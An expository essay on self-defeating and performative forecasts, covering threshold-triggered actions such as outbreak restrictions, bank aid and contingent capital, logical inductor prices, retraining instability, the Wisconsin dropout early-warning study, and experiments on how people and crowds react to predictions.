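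Takács goes too far in concluding that no deterministic system can be predicted, even by an all-knowing predictor. Turing proved that every tester is wrong about some program, but no single program makes every tester wrong. Any given program either halts or runs forever, so either a tester that always answers "halts" or one that always answers "runs forever" is right about it. The argument against scientific determinism also depends on defining it as predictability from within the world. It does not affect ordinary determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix the future.

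### Beliefs that make themselves wrong

In the cases so far, a forecaster could avoid the problem by keeping her forecast secret from the defier. This doesn't work if the claim is about her own beliefs. An example is the sentence "Your credence in this sentence is below one half", where a credence is a degree of belief from 0 to 1. If her credence is 0.3, the sentence is true. If it is 0.5 or 0.9, the sentence is false. A device that does the opposite of what a probability forecast favours follows the same pattern, but here the forecaster triggers the response just by having a credence, even if she never announces it.

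Suppose you understand the sentence and know your exact credence in it. At 0.3, you can see that the sentence is true, so you should raise your credence to 1. But then you can see that the sentence is false, so you should lower your credence to 0. A friend who knows your credence can believe the truth about the sentence without this problem.

In 2005 the philosophers Andy Egan and Adam Elga examined a related case, a person who believes she is an anti-expert, meaning that her opinions on a subject tend to be wrong. They argued that there is a limit to how strongly anyone can reasonably believe this. For a single claim, you cannot consistently be more than 50% confident that you are on the wrong side, provided you know your own credence. If your credence in the claim is 0.8, for example, you are on the wrong side only if the claim is false, and your credence in that is 0.2. Someone who learns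 that she is an anti-expert about a claim therefore has to change her mind about it, but the sentence above is built so that changing her mind never helps.

Michael Caie used a sentence of this kind in 2013 to argue against the requirement that credences be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Coherence requires your credences in a sentence and its negation to add up to 1. If the penalty for inaccuracy is the sum of the squared errors of the two credences, the best coherent choice is 0.5 for both. The sentence is then false, and the penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If you keep 0.5 for the sentence but raise your credence in its negation to 1, the penalty falls to 0.25, so the incoherent credences are more accurate.

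This seems to be a better argument against choosing credences for their accuracy than against coherence. A credence of 0.5 does well here because of its effect on the sentence, and anyone who knows she has that credence can tell that the sentence is false. The forecast of 0.5 in the outbreak example has the lowest expected penalty for a similar reason, although it is far from the true chance.

Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, raises a different worry about ideals such as coherence by asking what an ideally rational person should believe about her own perfection. The self-undermining sentence causes trouble without any such self-doubt, for someone who reasons perfectly and knows her own credence exactly. If she knows it only roughly, her credence can be so close to one half that she is unsure which side it falls on, and she then has no reason to change it.

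### Why a market price can settle at the threshold

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner in roughly this position. A logical inductor is a program that assigns a probability to every mathematical sentence each day, while a slower process searches for proofs. The probabilities can be treated as market prices, where a share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true. Traders, which are also programs, buy and sell shares at the day's price. To count as a logical inductor, the program must set prices so that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

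A mathematical sentence can describe a program, so it can also describe the logical inductor's own prices. For each day, take the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 80 cents." The paradox resistance theorem states that the price of each day's sentence on that day approaches 80 cents over time. The same holds for any other threshold strictly between 0 and 1. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents the same result and compares the sentence with a threshold of one half to the unexpected hanging, a puzzle about a prisoner who learns that he will be executed on a day he does not expect.

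No price for a day's sentence is accurate, because a price of 79.9 cents that day makes the sentence true and the share worth a dollar, while a price of 80 cents makes it false and the share worth nothing. Once the day is over, the logical inductor can eventually work out what the price was, and the price of that day's sentence moves to zero or a dollar.

To see why the prices approach 80 cents, suppose they stayed at 70. A trader could buy a share every day for 70 cents and collect a dollar. If they stayed at 90, a trader could sell a share every day for 90 cents and never pay out. Either trader would make unlimited profits, which the defining condition rules out. The same argument rules out any price that stays a fixed distance from 80 cents.

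The price can still settle near 80 cents, even though a buyer at 79.9 cents makes 20.1 cents, because a trader's orders must change continuously with the price. A trader cannot buy one share at any price below 80 cents and sell one at any price from 80 cents up, but he can buy one share at 79 cents or less and gradually reduce his order to nothing as the price rises to 80. The program that sets the price uses these orders to look for a price at which the traders as a group want neither to buy nor to sell. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) accordingly describes the day's price as an equilibrium that approximates a zero of a function.

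Continuous orders therefore always balance at some price, for the same reason as in the first section. Orders that jumped from buying to selling at 80 cents would skip zero, just as the difference between the true chance and the forecast does in the outbreak example. The sentence's truth value still changes suddenly at 80 cents, so the balancing price is not an accurate forecast of the sentence, only a price that traders of this kind cannot exploit indefinitely.

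The prices can also be right on average. *Logical Induction* includes a calibration theorem about sentences priced within a given range. If the share of them that are true converges, its limit lies within that range. If it converges here, about 80% of the sentences are true, so the price is slightly below 80 cents on about four days in five. A buyer then roughly breaks even, gaining about 20 cents on each of those four days and losing about 80 cents on the fifth. This is compatible with the proof that no fixed forecasting method is calibrated on every sequence, because the theorem gives only partial weight to prices near the edge of the range, whereas the proof uses a test that separates prices just below a threshold from prices at it.

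A similar market in the outbreak example would push the price towards 50 cents. For outbreaks to happen half the time, the price would have to be just below the threshold in about 57% of cases, where the risk is 80%, and at or just above it in the other 43%, where the risk is 10%. A hospital that took the price to mean a 50% risk in its own city would still be planning for the wrong risk, since the risk there would be either 80% or 10%.

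## When does a threshold for action rule out every accurate forecast?

A threshold rules out every accurate forecast when the action it triggers lowers the risk from at or above the threshold to below it. In the outbreak example, the authority's 50% threshold lies between the 80% risk without restrictions and the 10% risk with them.

### Where the threshold has to lie

Suppose an authority acts when the forecast risk is at least t, and the true risk is a without action and b with it. A forecast below t leaves the risk at a, so it can be accurate only if a is below t. A forecast of t or more brings the risk to b, so it can be accurate only if b is at least t. No forecast can be accurate exactly when a is at least t and b is below t. For an authority that restricts at 50%, this happens when the risk is at least 50% without restrictions and below 50% with them.

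| Risk without restrictions | Risk with restrictions | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 and 0.7 |

The risk may also vary with the exact forecast on each side of the threshold, for example because more people stay at home when they hear a higher number. Suppose the response function r is continuous everywhere except at the threshold t. Then no forecast is accurate if and only if r(p) is greater than p for every p below t and less than p for every p from t up. The true chance cannot be below 0, so the graph of r starts on or above the line r(p) = p. If no forecast below t is accurate, the graph never touches the line there, so it must stay above it all the way to t. Likewise, the true chance cannot be above 1, so the graph ends on or below the line, and if no forecast from t up is accurate, it must stay below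 the line from t to 1.

A policy that works well tends to meet this condition, because an authority would normally set its threshold at the highest risk it will tolerate and choose measures strong enough to bring the risk below that. A city at or above the threshold then has no accurate forecast unless the measures fail to bring its risk below the threshold.

Moving the threshold only moves the problem to other cities. Suppose restrictions always cut a city's risk to an eighth. If the authority lowers its threshold from 50% to 10%, the city with an 80% risk gets an accurate forecast of 10%, because that forecast now triggers restrictions. But a city with a 40% risk, which had an accurate forecast under the old threshold, now has none. A forecast of 40% triggers restrictions that cut its risk to 5%, while a forecast of 5% triggers no restrictions, so the risk stays at 40%.

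### Why an upward jump does no such harm

Sometimes the action makes the event more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues describe a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a loan applicant it expects to default, which makes default more likely. Suppose the applicant has a 10% chance of defaulting at the ordinary rate and a 20% chance at the higher one, and the bank charges the higher rate when the forecast is 15% or more. A forecast of either 10% or 20% would then be accurate.

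If r has no downward jumps, an accurate forecast exists, however many upward jumps r has. To see this, take the set of forecasts p that are right or too low, meaning that r(p) is at least p. The set contains 0, because a forecast of 0 cannot be too high. Let s be the least upper bound of the set, so that every forecast above s is too high.

The true chance at s cannot be below s. Either s belongs to the set, or there are forecasts in the set as close below s as we like, and the graph would have to drop at s to get under the line. Nor can the true chance be above s, because every forecast above s is too high, and the graph would have to drop just after s to get there. So r(s) equals s, and s is accurate. (If s is 1, the true chance cannot be above it anyway.)

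The applicant may of course care a great deal which of the two accurate forecasts the bank uses.

### Retraining against a threshold

A forecaster who doesn't know the response function may try to learn it from experience. In machine learning the usual method is retraining, or fitting the model again to the data that came in after its last release. As noted in the first section, this never works in a small example from *Performative Prediction*. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses a version in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast exceeds one half and 1 otherwise. So a is 1, b is 0, and the threshold lies between them.

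If the first forecast is 0, retraining produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, because each forecast causes the opposite outcome. Each new model fits the latest data with a squared penalty of 0, so testing it on past data would never reveal that its penalty rises to 1, the maximum, on release.

Retraining on all the data so far, rather than only the latest, makes the forecasts converge but does not make them accurate. If each round counts equally, the forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching one half. The outcome still alternates between 1 and 0, so in the long run each forecast misses by about one half. A predictor that minimizes its expected penalty would also report one half here, although the outcome that follows is certain.

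Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the response is mild enough. For a single probability and the squared penalty, the condition that guarantees exactly one accurate forecast is enough: the true chances produced by any two forecasts must be closer together than the forecasts themselves, by some fixed factor. No response with a jump can satisfy this, because two forecasts on either side of the threshold may be a thousandth apart while the true chances differ by a fixed amount.

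How much this matters depends on how often people act on thresholds. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) write that the assumption of a smooth response is false in many practical applications, citing studies of medicine, online search and a system that Wisconsin ran for its public schools.

### A measured case: the Wisconsin early-warning system

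From 2012 to 2023 the state's education department gave schools a score estimating each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. It computed the score from more than 40 facts about the pupil and the school. It also labelled pupils as being at low, moderate or high risk of dropping out, and counsellors used these labels to decide whom to look at first as a new class entered ninth grade.

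The system added a margin of error, about 0.03 for nearly everyone, to each pupil's score and labelled the pupil high-risk if the result was below a fixed cutoff of 0.785. In effect, pupils who scored below about 0.755 received the high-risk label. About 11% of pupils received it each year.

A forecast that a pupil is unlikely to graduate should raise the pupil's chance of graduating if the resulting high-risk label brings help. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, say that such a label ought to be a "self-negating" prophecy. They tested this with a regression discontinuity design, comparing pupils just on either side of the cutoff for the label. These pupils are much alike except for the label, so a gap in their graduation rates estimates its effect. The comparison covered pupils within one point of the cutoff,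 in districts whose staff logged on to the system at least once a year.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Both estimates point in the expected direction, but neither rules out an effect of zero, as Perdomo, Britton and colleagues acknowledge. If the high-risk label had no effect, a gap of at least 4.8 points in either direction would still occur by chance about 17% of the time. Farina and Perdomo later cite the study as showing that pupils' chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff, and write the chance above it as *much* smaller than the chance below it. The original estimates do not support wording that strong.

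Even if the 4.8-point estimate is correct, the jump would rule out an accurate forecast for few pupils. Suppose the high-risk label adds 4.8 points to every pupil's chance. A pupil with a 73% chance under the moderate label then has a 77.8% chance under the high-risk one. If the school is told 73%, she gets the high-risk label and her chance becomes 77.8%. If it is told 77.8%, she gets the moderate label and her chance is 73%. No forecast is accurate for her, but one near the cutoff is wrong by less than three points. The same holds for any pupil whose chance under the moderate label is between 70.7% and 75.5%. A pupil with a 60% chance has an accurate forecast, 64.8%. If the effect were 11.6 points, the upper end of the confidence interval, the range would start at 63.9%. With no effect, every pupil would have an accurate forecast.

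The pupils in the comparison were probably outside this range. The scores were consistently too low, and about 83% of moderate-risk pupils graduated on time. So the true chance seems to lie above the line on both sides of the jump at the cutoff, and an accurate forecast for these pupils would have been higher. Ordinary error was also far larger than anything the threshold caused. Among pupils who graduated at a rate of 80%, scores were about 35% for White pupils and closer to 60% for non-White pupils.

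It is hard to say why the effect was small or absent. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically collected data on what schools did in response to the scores. The department recommended, but did not require, that schools attend to high-risk pupils first, so its threshold was much weaker than the authority's rule in the outbreak example.

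### Prices that trigger a rescue

A share price is also a public forecast, the market's estimate of what the share is worth. Some economists have proposed that bank supervisors act on share prices, because traders often know things that appear in accounts only later.

Suppose a bank is worth 90 unaided, and its supervisor adds 20 whenever the market price is below 100. At any price below 100, the bank receives the aid and is worth 110. At any price of 100 or more, it receives nothing and is worth 90, so no price is accurate. The same is true of every bank worth at least 80 but less than 100 unaided. A bank worth 70 unaided does have an accurate price, 90, because that price is still low enough to trigger the aid.

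*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) studies a supervisor, or a company board, who acts on judgment rather than a fixed rule. The supervisor wants to step in only if the firm's underlying value is low, but cannot see that value and tries to infer it from the price. A middling price can come from either a weak firm or a sound one. If the supervisor aided every bank worth less than 100, a bank worth 85 would trade at 105 because traders would expect the aid, and a sound bank worth 105 would also trade at 105.

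What he can do then depends on how much he knows from other sources. If his own information is precise, he can learn the rest from the price, and the only possible outcome is the one he wants. If it is moderately precise, there are also possible outcomes in which he misreads the market and steps in too often or too rarely. If it is poor, he cannot carry out his preferred policy. In the example, an examiner whose own estimate is always less than 10 from the truth can tell the bank worth 85 from the one worth 105. Both prices are then correct, because his decision no longer depends on the price alone.

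If the action lowers the value of the shares, the difficulty disappears however little the supervisor knows, because lower prices always mean weaker banks. This happens, for example, when a supervisor sells off a bank's assets cheaply to pay depositors. Bond and colleagues credit Bernanke and Woodford with an early version of the puzzle, from 1997, about central banks that follow inflation forecasts.

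They also suggest a second market, in a security that pays 1 if the supervisor acts and nothing otherwise. In the example, the bank worth 85 and the sound bank would both have a share price of 105, but the security's price would be 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The supervisor can subtract 20 times the security's price from the share price to get the bank's value without aid. He can then aid exactly the banks worth less than 100, with both prices correct.

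### Debt that turns into shares

Price triggers became a practical matter after the 2008 financial crisis, in proposals for contingent capital. This is bank debt that converts into shares when the bank gets into trouble, which reduces what the bank owes when raising money is hardest. Many of the proposals tied conversion to the bank's own share price.

Prescott (2011), in *Contingent Capital*, gives the example of a bank with one share and a debt of 1, which converts into shares if the share price is 1.5 or less. Suppose the debt converts into half a share, which raises the value of the existing share. If the bank's assets are worth 2.4, the share is worth 1.4 without conversion, so the debt should convert. But after conversion there are 1.5 shares worth 1.6 each, which is above the threshold, so the debt should not have converted. No share price is consistent with the rule when the assets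 are worth more than 2.25 but no more than 2.5.

If the debt instead converts into a whole share, conversion hurts the existing owner. A bank worth 2.8 then has a share price of 1.4 if traders expect conversion and 1.8 if they don't, and both prices are consistent with the rule. As in the outbreak example, the result depends on whether the value jumps up or down at the threshold. When the debt converts into half a share, the share's value drops as the price crosses 1.5 from below, so no price is right, whereas with a whole share the value rises and two prices are right.

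Only conversion into exactly two thirds of a share avoids both problems in this example, because the share is then worth 1.5 at the point of conversion whether or not the debt converts. Sundaresan and Wang (2015), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, argued more generally that a unique price exists only if nobody expects conversion to transfer value between shareholders and lenders. That condition would conflict with many of the proposals, which meant conversion to punish owners whose bank took too much risk.

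Later work showed that the restriction was too strong. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) identified an error that invalidates Sundaresan and Wang's first theorem, and found a unique share price in cases where conversion penalises shareholders. In Prescott's example, traders set one price and the rule applies at once. If trading is continuous, the price falls gradually as the bank weakens, because traders allow for the growing chance of conversion, and it reaches the trigger without jumping past it. This largely removes the problem of several prices. Continuous trading doesn't help when conversion benefits shareholders, since a falling price would then set off an event that pushes the price back up. In both kinds of model, the price can be right only if crossing the trigger downwards does not raise the share's value.

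Evidence from real trading was scarce when Prescott wrote, as Sundaresan and Wang had counted only four issues of such debt. But he reports laboratory markets that he ran with Davis and Korenok, in which volunteers traded shares of an imaginary bank. The results broadly matched the theory, with some caveats. Traders settled on a variety of prices, and the debt sometimes converted when it should not have or failed to convert when it should have. Trading evidently still produces a price when no price is right, and a supervisor who relies on that price may act in the wrong cases.

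### Does it help to smooth the threshold?

The authority could avoid this problem by replacing the jump with a slope. Suppose that in the outbreak example the true chance falls in a straight line from 0.8 at a forecast of 0.49 to 0.1 at a forecast of 0.51, because the authority becomes steadily more likely to restrict. The response is now continuous, so an accurate forecast exists. It solves 0.8 − 35(p − 0.49) = p, which gives p ≈ 0.4986.

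The slope of 35 makes this forecast very sensitive to small errors. Announcing a figure half a percentage point too high lowers the true chance by 17.5 points, to about 32%, and announcing one half a point too low raises it to about 67%. The forecaster would make the same error if she announced 0.4986 but had misjudged the point at which the authority begins to act by half a point. Few forecasters know a government's intentions that precisely.

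When the authority spreads its response over a wider range of forecasts, a forecast error changes the outcome less. With the wavering authority from the first section, which spreads its response over ten points of forecast, a half-point error moves the outcome by only 3.5 points. Retraining converges only if the authority spreads its response over more than 70 points, because the true chance falls by 70 points in all. On the two-point slope, a forecaster who starts at 49.9%, almost exactly right, sees outbreaks 48.5% of the time. If she then announces 48.5%, she sees them 80% of the time, and when she announces 80%, she sees them 10% of the time, which puts her back in the cycle that the sharp threshold produces.

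She can escape the cycle by shifting her forecast only a fiftieth of the way towards the latest observed frequency each time. While her forecast is on the slope, its error then shrinks by 72% a round, and she settles at 0.4986. This requires many cities with the same response, and enough outbreaks and non-outbreaks at each step to measure a frequency. There may be no such easy method for models with many adjustable parameters. Farina and Perdomo report a proof that finding a stable model can be computationally intractable when the response is continuous but steep.

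Smoothing can also leave the city at higher risk. The accurate forecast has to lie on the slope, so the authority restricts only about 43% of the time and the city's risk is about 50%. Under the sharp threshold, any forecast of 50% or more would have been wrong but would have brought the risk down to 10%. An authority that cares more about preventing outbreaks than about accurate forecasts has no reason to smooth its response.

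The trade-off is better for the bank, because a supervisor can give aid in any amount. Suppose the supervisor gives 20 in aid when the price is 90 or less, 1 less for each unit the price is above 90, and nothing when it is 110 or more. The right price for a bank worth 90 is then 100, because the bank receives 10 in aid at that price. The right price is 97.5 for a bank worth 85 and 102.5 for one worth 95, so a higher price again means a stronger bank. A price that is wrong by 1 changes the bank's value by only 1.

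Prescott gives a similar rule for contingent capital, in which the number of new shares varies with the price so that the share price falls smoothly as the bank's value falls. In his example the share price falls from 1.5 to 0.25 as the bank's value falls from 2.5 to 2, and then more slowly, to 0.10 at a value of 0.5. The rule has to leave the old shareholders something even in a very weak bank, because if conversion wiped them out, a price of zero would be consistent with the rule for every bank, however sound.

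## Do real people and crowds defy forecasts about themselves?

Few people behave like Scriven's contrarian. In experiments that show people a forecast of what they will choose, most do roughly what they would have done anyway, and some move towards the forecast. A crowd can make a forecast fail without anyone intending it, if everyone reacts to the same news in the same way.

### People who see a forecast of their own choice

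Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, ran an online experiment with 754 people. Each person decided how much of 200 points, worth £2, to give to a stranger. A program trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions of this kind used facts such as age, education and income to predict whether the gift would be up to a quarter of the points, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. Only some people saw their prediction before deciding.

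Seeing the prediction did not significantly push people out of the predicted range. People who saw it gave less, however, averaging 31.5% of the points against 35.8% in the group that saw no prediction. Signs of defiance were clearest among people who scored above the median for reactance, the urge to resist anything that seems to limit one's freedom. The study estimated that a prediction led them to give about 3.8 percentage points less than the range it named.

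The smaller gifts are weak evidence of defiance. In a third group, a human expert decided whether each person would see a prediction. People whose expert rejected the program saw no prediction and gave the least, about 29%. So at least part of the effect does not depend on seeing a forecast. Giving less also leaves people more for themselves, which makes defiance hard to tell from self-interest.

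The forecasts were not very accurate to begin with. Across all groups, 460 of the 754 gifts (61%) fell in the predicted range, about the same as the program's accuracy on past data. But roughly 70% of the data lay in the middle range, so always predicting that range would have been more accurate.

An older experiment found more resistance. As Gorny and colleagues describe it, Hannah and others (1975) gave people a personality test, then asked them to choose between pairs of card designs, telling them that the test predicted their choices with low, medium or high accuracy. People who believed the accuracy was medium or high went against the predictions more often than those who believed it was low. The pay was the same whatever they chose, so they lost almost nothing by picking the other card. This fits Scriven's condition that people must value surprising the forecaster more than what they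 lose by choosing the worse option.

People may also move towards a forecast. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) studied 566 people who played the borrower in an investment game. An investor can give the borrower 10 units, which the experimenters triple to 30, and the borrower chooses how much to return. A program predicted whether each borrower would return more than 10. Before learning their own prediction, borrowers said how much they would return under each one.

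| What the borrower hears | Average return if the investor saw the prediction | Average return if the investor did not |
|---|---|---|
| "More than 10" | 13.45 | 13.22 |
| "10 or less" | 9.13 | 10.45 |

Borrowers who heard no prediction returned 12.15. If the investor had seen the prediction, either forecast would have been accurate for the average repayment, though not for every borrower. This is an upward response, which can give a forecaster two accurate forecasts instead of none. Bauer and Gill think that a forecast gives people a reference point for what others expect. A borrower who knows that the investor read a poor forecast and invested anyway can also tell himself that she did not expect much back.

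Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, hid the forecast until people had chosen. One box held a sure dollar and the other held either three dollars or nothing. People could take both boxes or only the uncertain one. The experimenters said that an AI had put three dollars in the uncertain box if it predicted that the person would take that box alone. Of 100 people, 41 gave up the sure dollar, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel filled the box. There was no real prediction and the contents could no longer change, so these 41 people lost a dollar by acting as a good forecaster would have expected.

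In a version with five rounds and 201 people, the supposed AI made the same prediction about a person in every round and revealed it after each choice. Its accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The payoffs explain much of the rise. When the prediction was "both boxes", the uncertain box was always empty, and people gradually learned to take both boxes for the sure dollar. When it was "one box", taking both would have earned a dollar more and proved the AI wrong, yet the share who took both stayed about the same.

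None of these experiments rewarded people separately for surprising the forecaster. They show that people rarely want to defy a forecast of an everyday choice, but not what the same people would do for a large enough prize.

### Forecasts the person never hears

People cannot defy a guess that is kept from them, as in studies where neuroscientists used brain scans to guess whether someone was about to add or subtract two numbers. The guesses, made up to four seconds before the person reported having decided, were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013) suspect that the guesses relied partly on patterns in the order of the choices. The group that ran the scans disagrees in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues,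 2014).

A forecaster can use either kind of clue. If someone who tries to choose at random switches from his last choice 60% of the time, a machine that always predicts a switch will be right 60% of the time without a scanner. If he heard each prediction in advance and was determined to defy it, he could reduce that figure to zero. Hearing the forecast would probably make little difference to someone like the givers in Gorny and colleagues' experiment.

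### The bar that everyone avoids or everyone visits

In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described a problem about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide separately whether to go. An evening there is pleasant if fewer than 60 people come and unpleasant otherwise.

Suppose that everyone hears and believes the same attendance forecast. If it is below 60, all 100 people go. If it is 60 or more, nobody does. Attendance is then always 100 or 0, but forecasting either one produces the other, so no forecast can be accurate. All 100 people just want a pleasant evening, and none of them is trying to defy the forecast.

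A forecast can fail even if many people ignore it. Suppose 40 people go to the bar every week, 30 never go, and 30 follow the forecast, going only if it predicts fewer than 60 people. A forecast below 60 brings 70 people and a forecast of 60 or more brings 40, so no forecast is accurate. With only 15 followers, a forecast of 55 would be right, because all 15 would join the 40 regulars. No accurate forecast exists when there are fewer than 60 regulars but enough followers to bring the total to 60 or more.

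Arthur was interested in what people do without a shared forecast. In his computer simulations, each person kept several rules of thumb for predicting attendance from past weeks and acted on whichever had worked best lately. Weekly attendance went up and down but averaged about 60. This required the rules to disagree, because any rule that everyone trusted would have emptied or filled the bar.

### Drivers choosing between two roads

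Economists study similar situations in market-entry games, in which each player either enters a market or stays out for a fixed payment. The payment for entering falls as more players enter. If entering paid 20 minus the number of entrants and staying out paid 8, the two choices would pay the same when 12 players entered. In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) describe their experiment as much like a market-entry game with two markets.

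In one experiment, groups of 18 students chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The main road took 6 units of time plus 2 for each driver on it, and the side road took 12 plus 3 for each driver. With 12 drivers on the main road and 6 on the side road, both take 30 units, and nobody gains by switching.

The averages came very close to this. A mean of 5.98 drivers took the side road over six sessions in which drivers learned only their own travel time, and 6.06 over six in which they learned both times. But the number never settled, and its standard deviation, or typical swing from round to round, was between 1.53 and 1.94 drivers. A swing of two matters to the drivers because with 8 on the side road, that road takes 36 and the main road takes 26.

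A forecast of 6 would therefore have been almost exactly right on average but often wrong on a given day. Announcing it would give no one a reason to change roads, because both roads would take the same time. The bar has no such number, because an evening with 59 people is pleasant and one with 60 is not.

About 44% of drivers tended to change roads after a slow trip, while another 14% tended to change after a fast one, presumably because they expected others to crowd onto that road next time. The remaining 42% fitted neither pattern. If all 18 drivers had changed roads after a slow trip, the swings would have been much larger.

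### Telling drivers what to expect

Selten and colleagues warn that drivers may overreact to traffic information, and that traffic forecasts have to include drivers' behaviour. Suppose that, on their two roads, 3 drivers plan to take the side road and 15 the main road, so that the side road would take 21 and the main road 36. If the radio announces these times and all 15 main-road drivers switch, the side road takes 66. If only 3 of them switch, both roads take 30, so the announced times are wrong in either case.

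Suppose the number of drivers who switch is proportional to the announced gap, with 3 switching for a gap of 15. (Each driver can stand for a thousand cars, so half a driver makes sense.) Every switch narrows the real gap by 5. If the announced gap is 7.5, then 1.5 drivers switch and the real gap falls from 15 to 7.5, so the forecast is accurate. But it leaves the main road slower, while the false forecast of 15 would have balanced the roads.

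Knorr, Chmura and Schreckenberg (2014), in *Route choice in the presence of a toll road*, tested how many drivers should receive traffic information. They note that a congestion warning can be a "self-destroying prophecy", because drivers who avoid the jam create another elsewhere. In their experiments, groups of 18 chose 50 times between a toll road and a free one. In one version, the drivers simply chose. In another, all of them saw how many intended to take each road and could then change their minds. In a third, they could see this only by paying a small fee, and only two or three did so in a typical round.

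The standard deviation of the number of drivers on the free road was 2.17 with no information, 1.75 when everyone had it and 1.44 when only the buyers did. Knorr and colleagues conclude that giving everyone the same information brings no significant benefit, but giving it to a few improves the use of the roads. This seems to be because a count of drivers' intentions stays nearly accurate if few people see it. The buyers did not obviously profit, since in each session of the paid version the driver with the highest total costs had bought the information between 18 and 48 times.

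Earlier work on traffic guidance reached similar conclusions, as Knorr and colleagues report it. Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey (1991) concluded that one driver can gain from private information but that all drivers may be worse off if everyone has it. Emmerink and others (1995) found information useful only if no more than 20% of drivers had it. Knorr and colleagues suggest giving some drivers no information or false information. That might spread the traffic better, but those drivers would not get accurate information and might stop listening once they noticed.

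### Why a crowd is easier to forecast than one defier

A forecast that 550 of 1,000 people will turn left does not predict which way any one of them will turn, so a person who wants to defy it has no prediction about their own choice to defy. Chance also matters less in a large group. If 18 drivers each chose at random, taking the main road with a probability of 68%, the number on each road would have a standard deviation of about 2, or 11% of the drivers. For 18,000 drivers it would be about 62, or a third of one percent. These figures assume that the drivers choose independently, but a broadcast that reaches all of them can make their choices depend on each other.

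People also differ in how high a forecast must be before they react. In the outbreak example, suppose no authority imposes restrictions and 1,000 residents decide for themselves when to stay at home. One does so if the forecast is 0.1% or more, the next if it is 0.2% or more, and so on up to 100%. Each person who stays at home lowers the chance of an outbreak by 0.07 percentage points, so all 1,000 together lower it from 80% to 10%, as the authority's restrictions do.

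| Announced forecast | True chance with the authority's single threshold | True chance with 1,000 separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.471 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The residents' response falls in 1,000 small steps. Because each step is a downward jump, no forecast is exactly accurate, but a forecast of 47% is wrong by only a tenth of a point, which nobody could detect. The response is also mild enough for retraining to work. A forecaster who starts at 80% sees outbreaks 24% of the time. When she then announces 24%, she sees them 63% of the time, and her later forecasts close in on 47%.

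The more people share a threshold, the less smooth the response is. Suppose that 400 of the residents stay at home once the forecast reaches 50%, perhaps because newspapers treat "more likely than not" as the moment to worry, and that the other 600 have thresholds spread evenly as before. The true chance is then about 59% when the forecast is just below 50%, and drops to 31% when the forecast is 50%. No forecast is accurate, and the best one misses by about 9 points. If only 100 people share that threshold, the drop is 7 points and a forecast of 49.1% is accurate to within a tenth of a point.

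## Does it help to state a probability, or to pick the forecast at random?

A forecaster facing a defier may try to use chance in three ways. She can announce a probability, such as "there is a 50% chance that he will go left", which is a claim about him. She can toss a coin to choose between "left" and "right" and announce the result, which is an ordinary point forecast. Or she can tell him only that she tossed a fair coin to choose her forecast, and keep the result in a sealed envelope until he has moved.

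People easily confuse stating a probability with picking the forecast at random, because "50% left, 50% right" could describe either the defier or the forecaster's coin toss. If the defier always goes left, the statement is false of him but still true of the coin toss.

### Testing each on a defier

| What the forecaster announces | What the defier can react to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a 50% chance that he will go left" | The stated chance | Accurate only if he then goes left with a chance of one half |
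| "Left" or "right", after a fair coin toss | The drawn forecast | Wrong every time |
| That she has tossed a fair coin, but not the result | Only the odds | Right half the time |

Picking the forecast at random doesn't help the forecaster if she announces the result, because the defier does the opposite of whatever forecast he hears.

The secret draw works better. If he goes left with probability x, a fair coin matches him with probability x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2, whatever x is. The coin has to be fair because if it favoured "left" by 60 to 40 and he knew this, he would always go right and she would be correct only 40% of the time. If she draws evenly from n options, she is correct one time in n.

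This success is modest, because someone who knew nothing about the defier could do equally well, and a friend who looked in the envelope would learn nothing about which way he will go. The coin guarantees only that he cannot push her success rate below one half, even if he knows her method. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration*, describe the same limit in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Choosing at random may be a player's best strategy, but not if the opponent sees the result before moving.

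### Can a defier falsify a stated chance?

A single choice cannot refute a forecast of 50%, which makes a probability look safer than it is. If the defier always goes left when he hears "50%", the true chance of left is 100%, and the forecast is 50 points too low. Twenty trials are enough to detect the error, since a true chance of 50% would produce twenty lefts in a row only about once in a million tries.

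Scriven considered the objection that predictions about chances remain true after they are made public. He replied that if the predictor concludes that someone will choose from a given group of options r% of the time, the person can choose from it (100 − r)% of the time instead. This falsifies a forecast of 70%, but not one of 50%.

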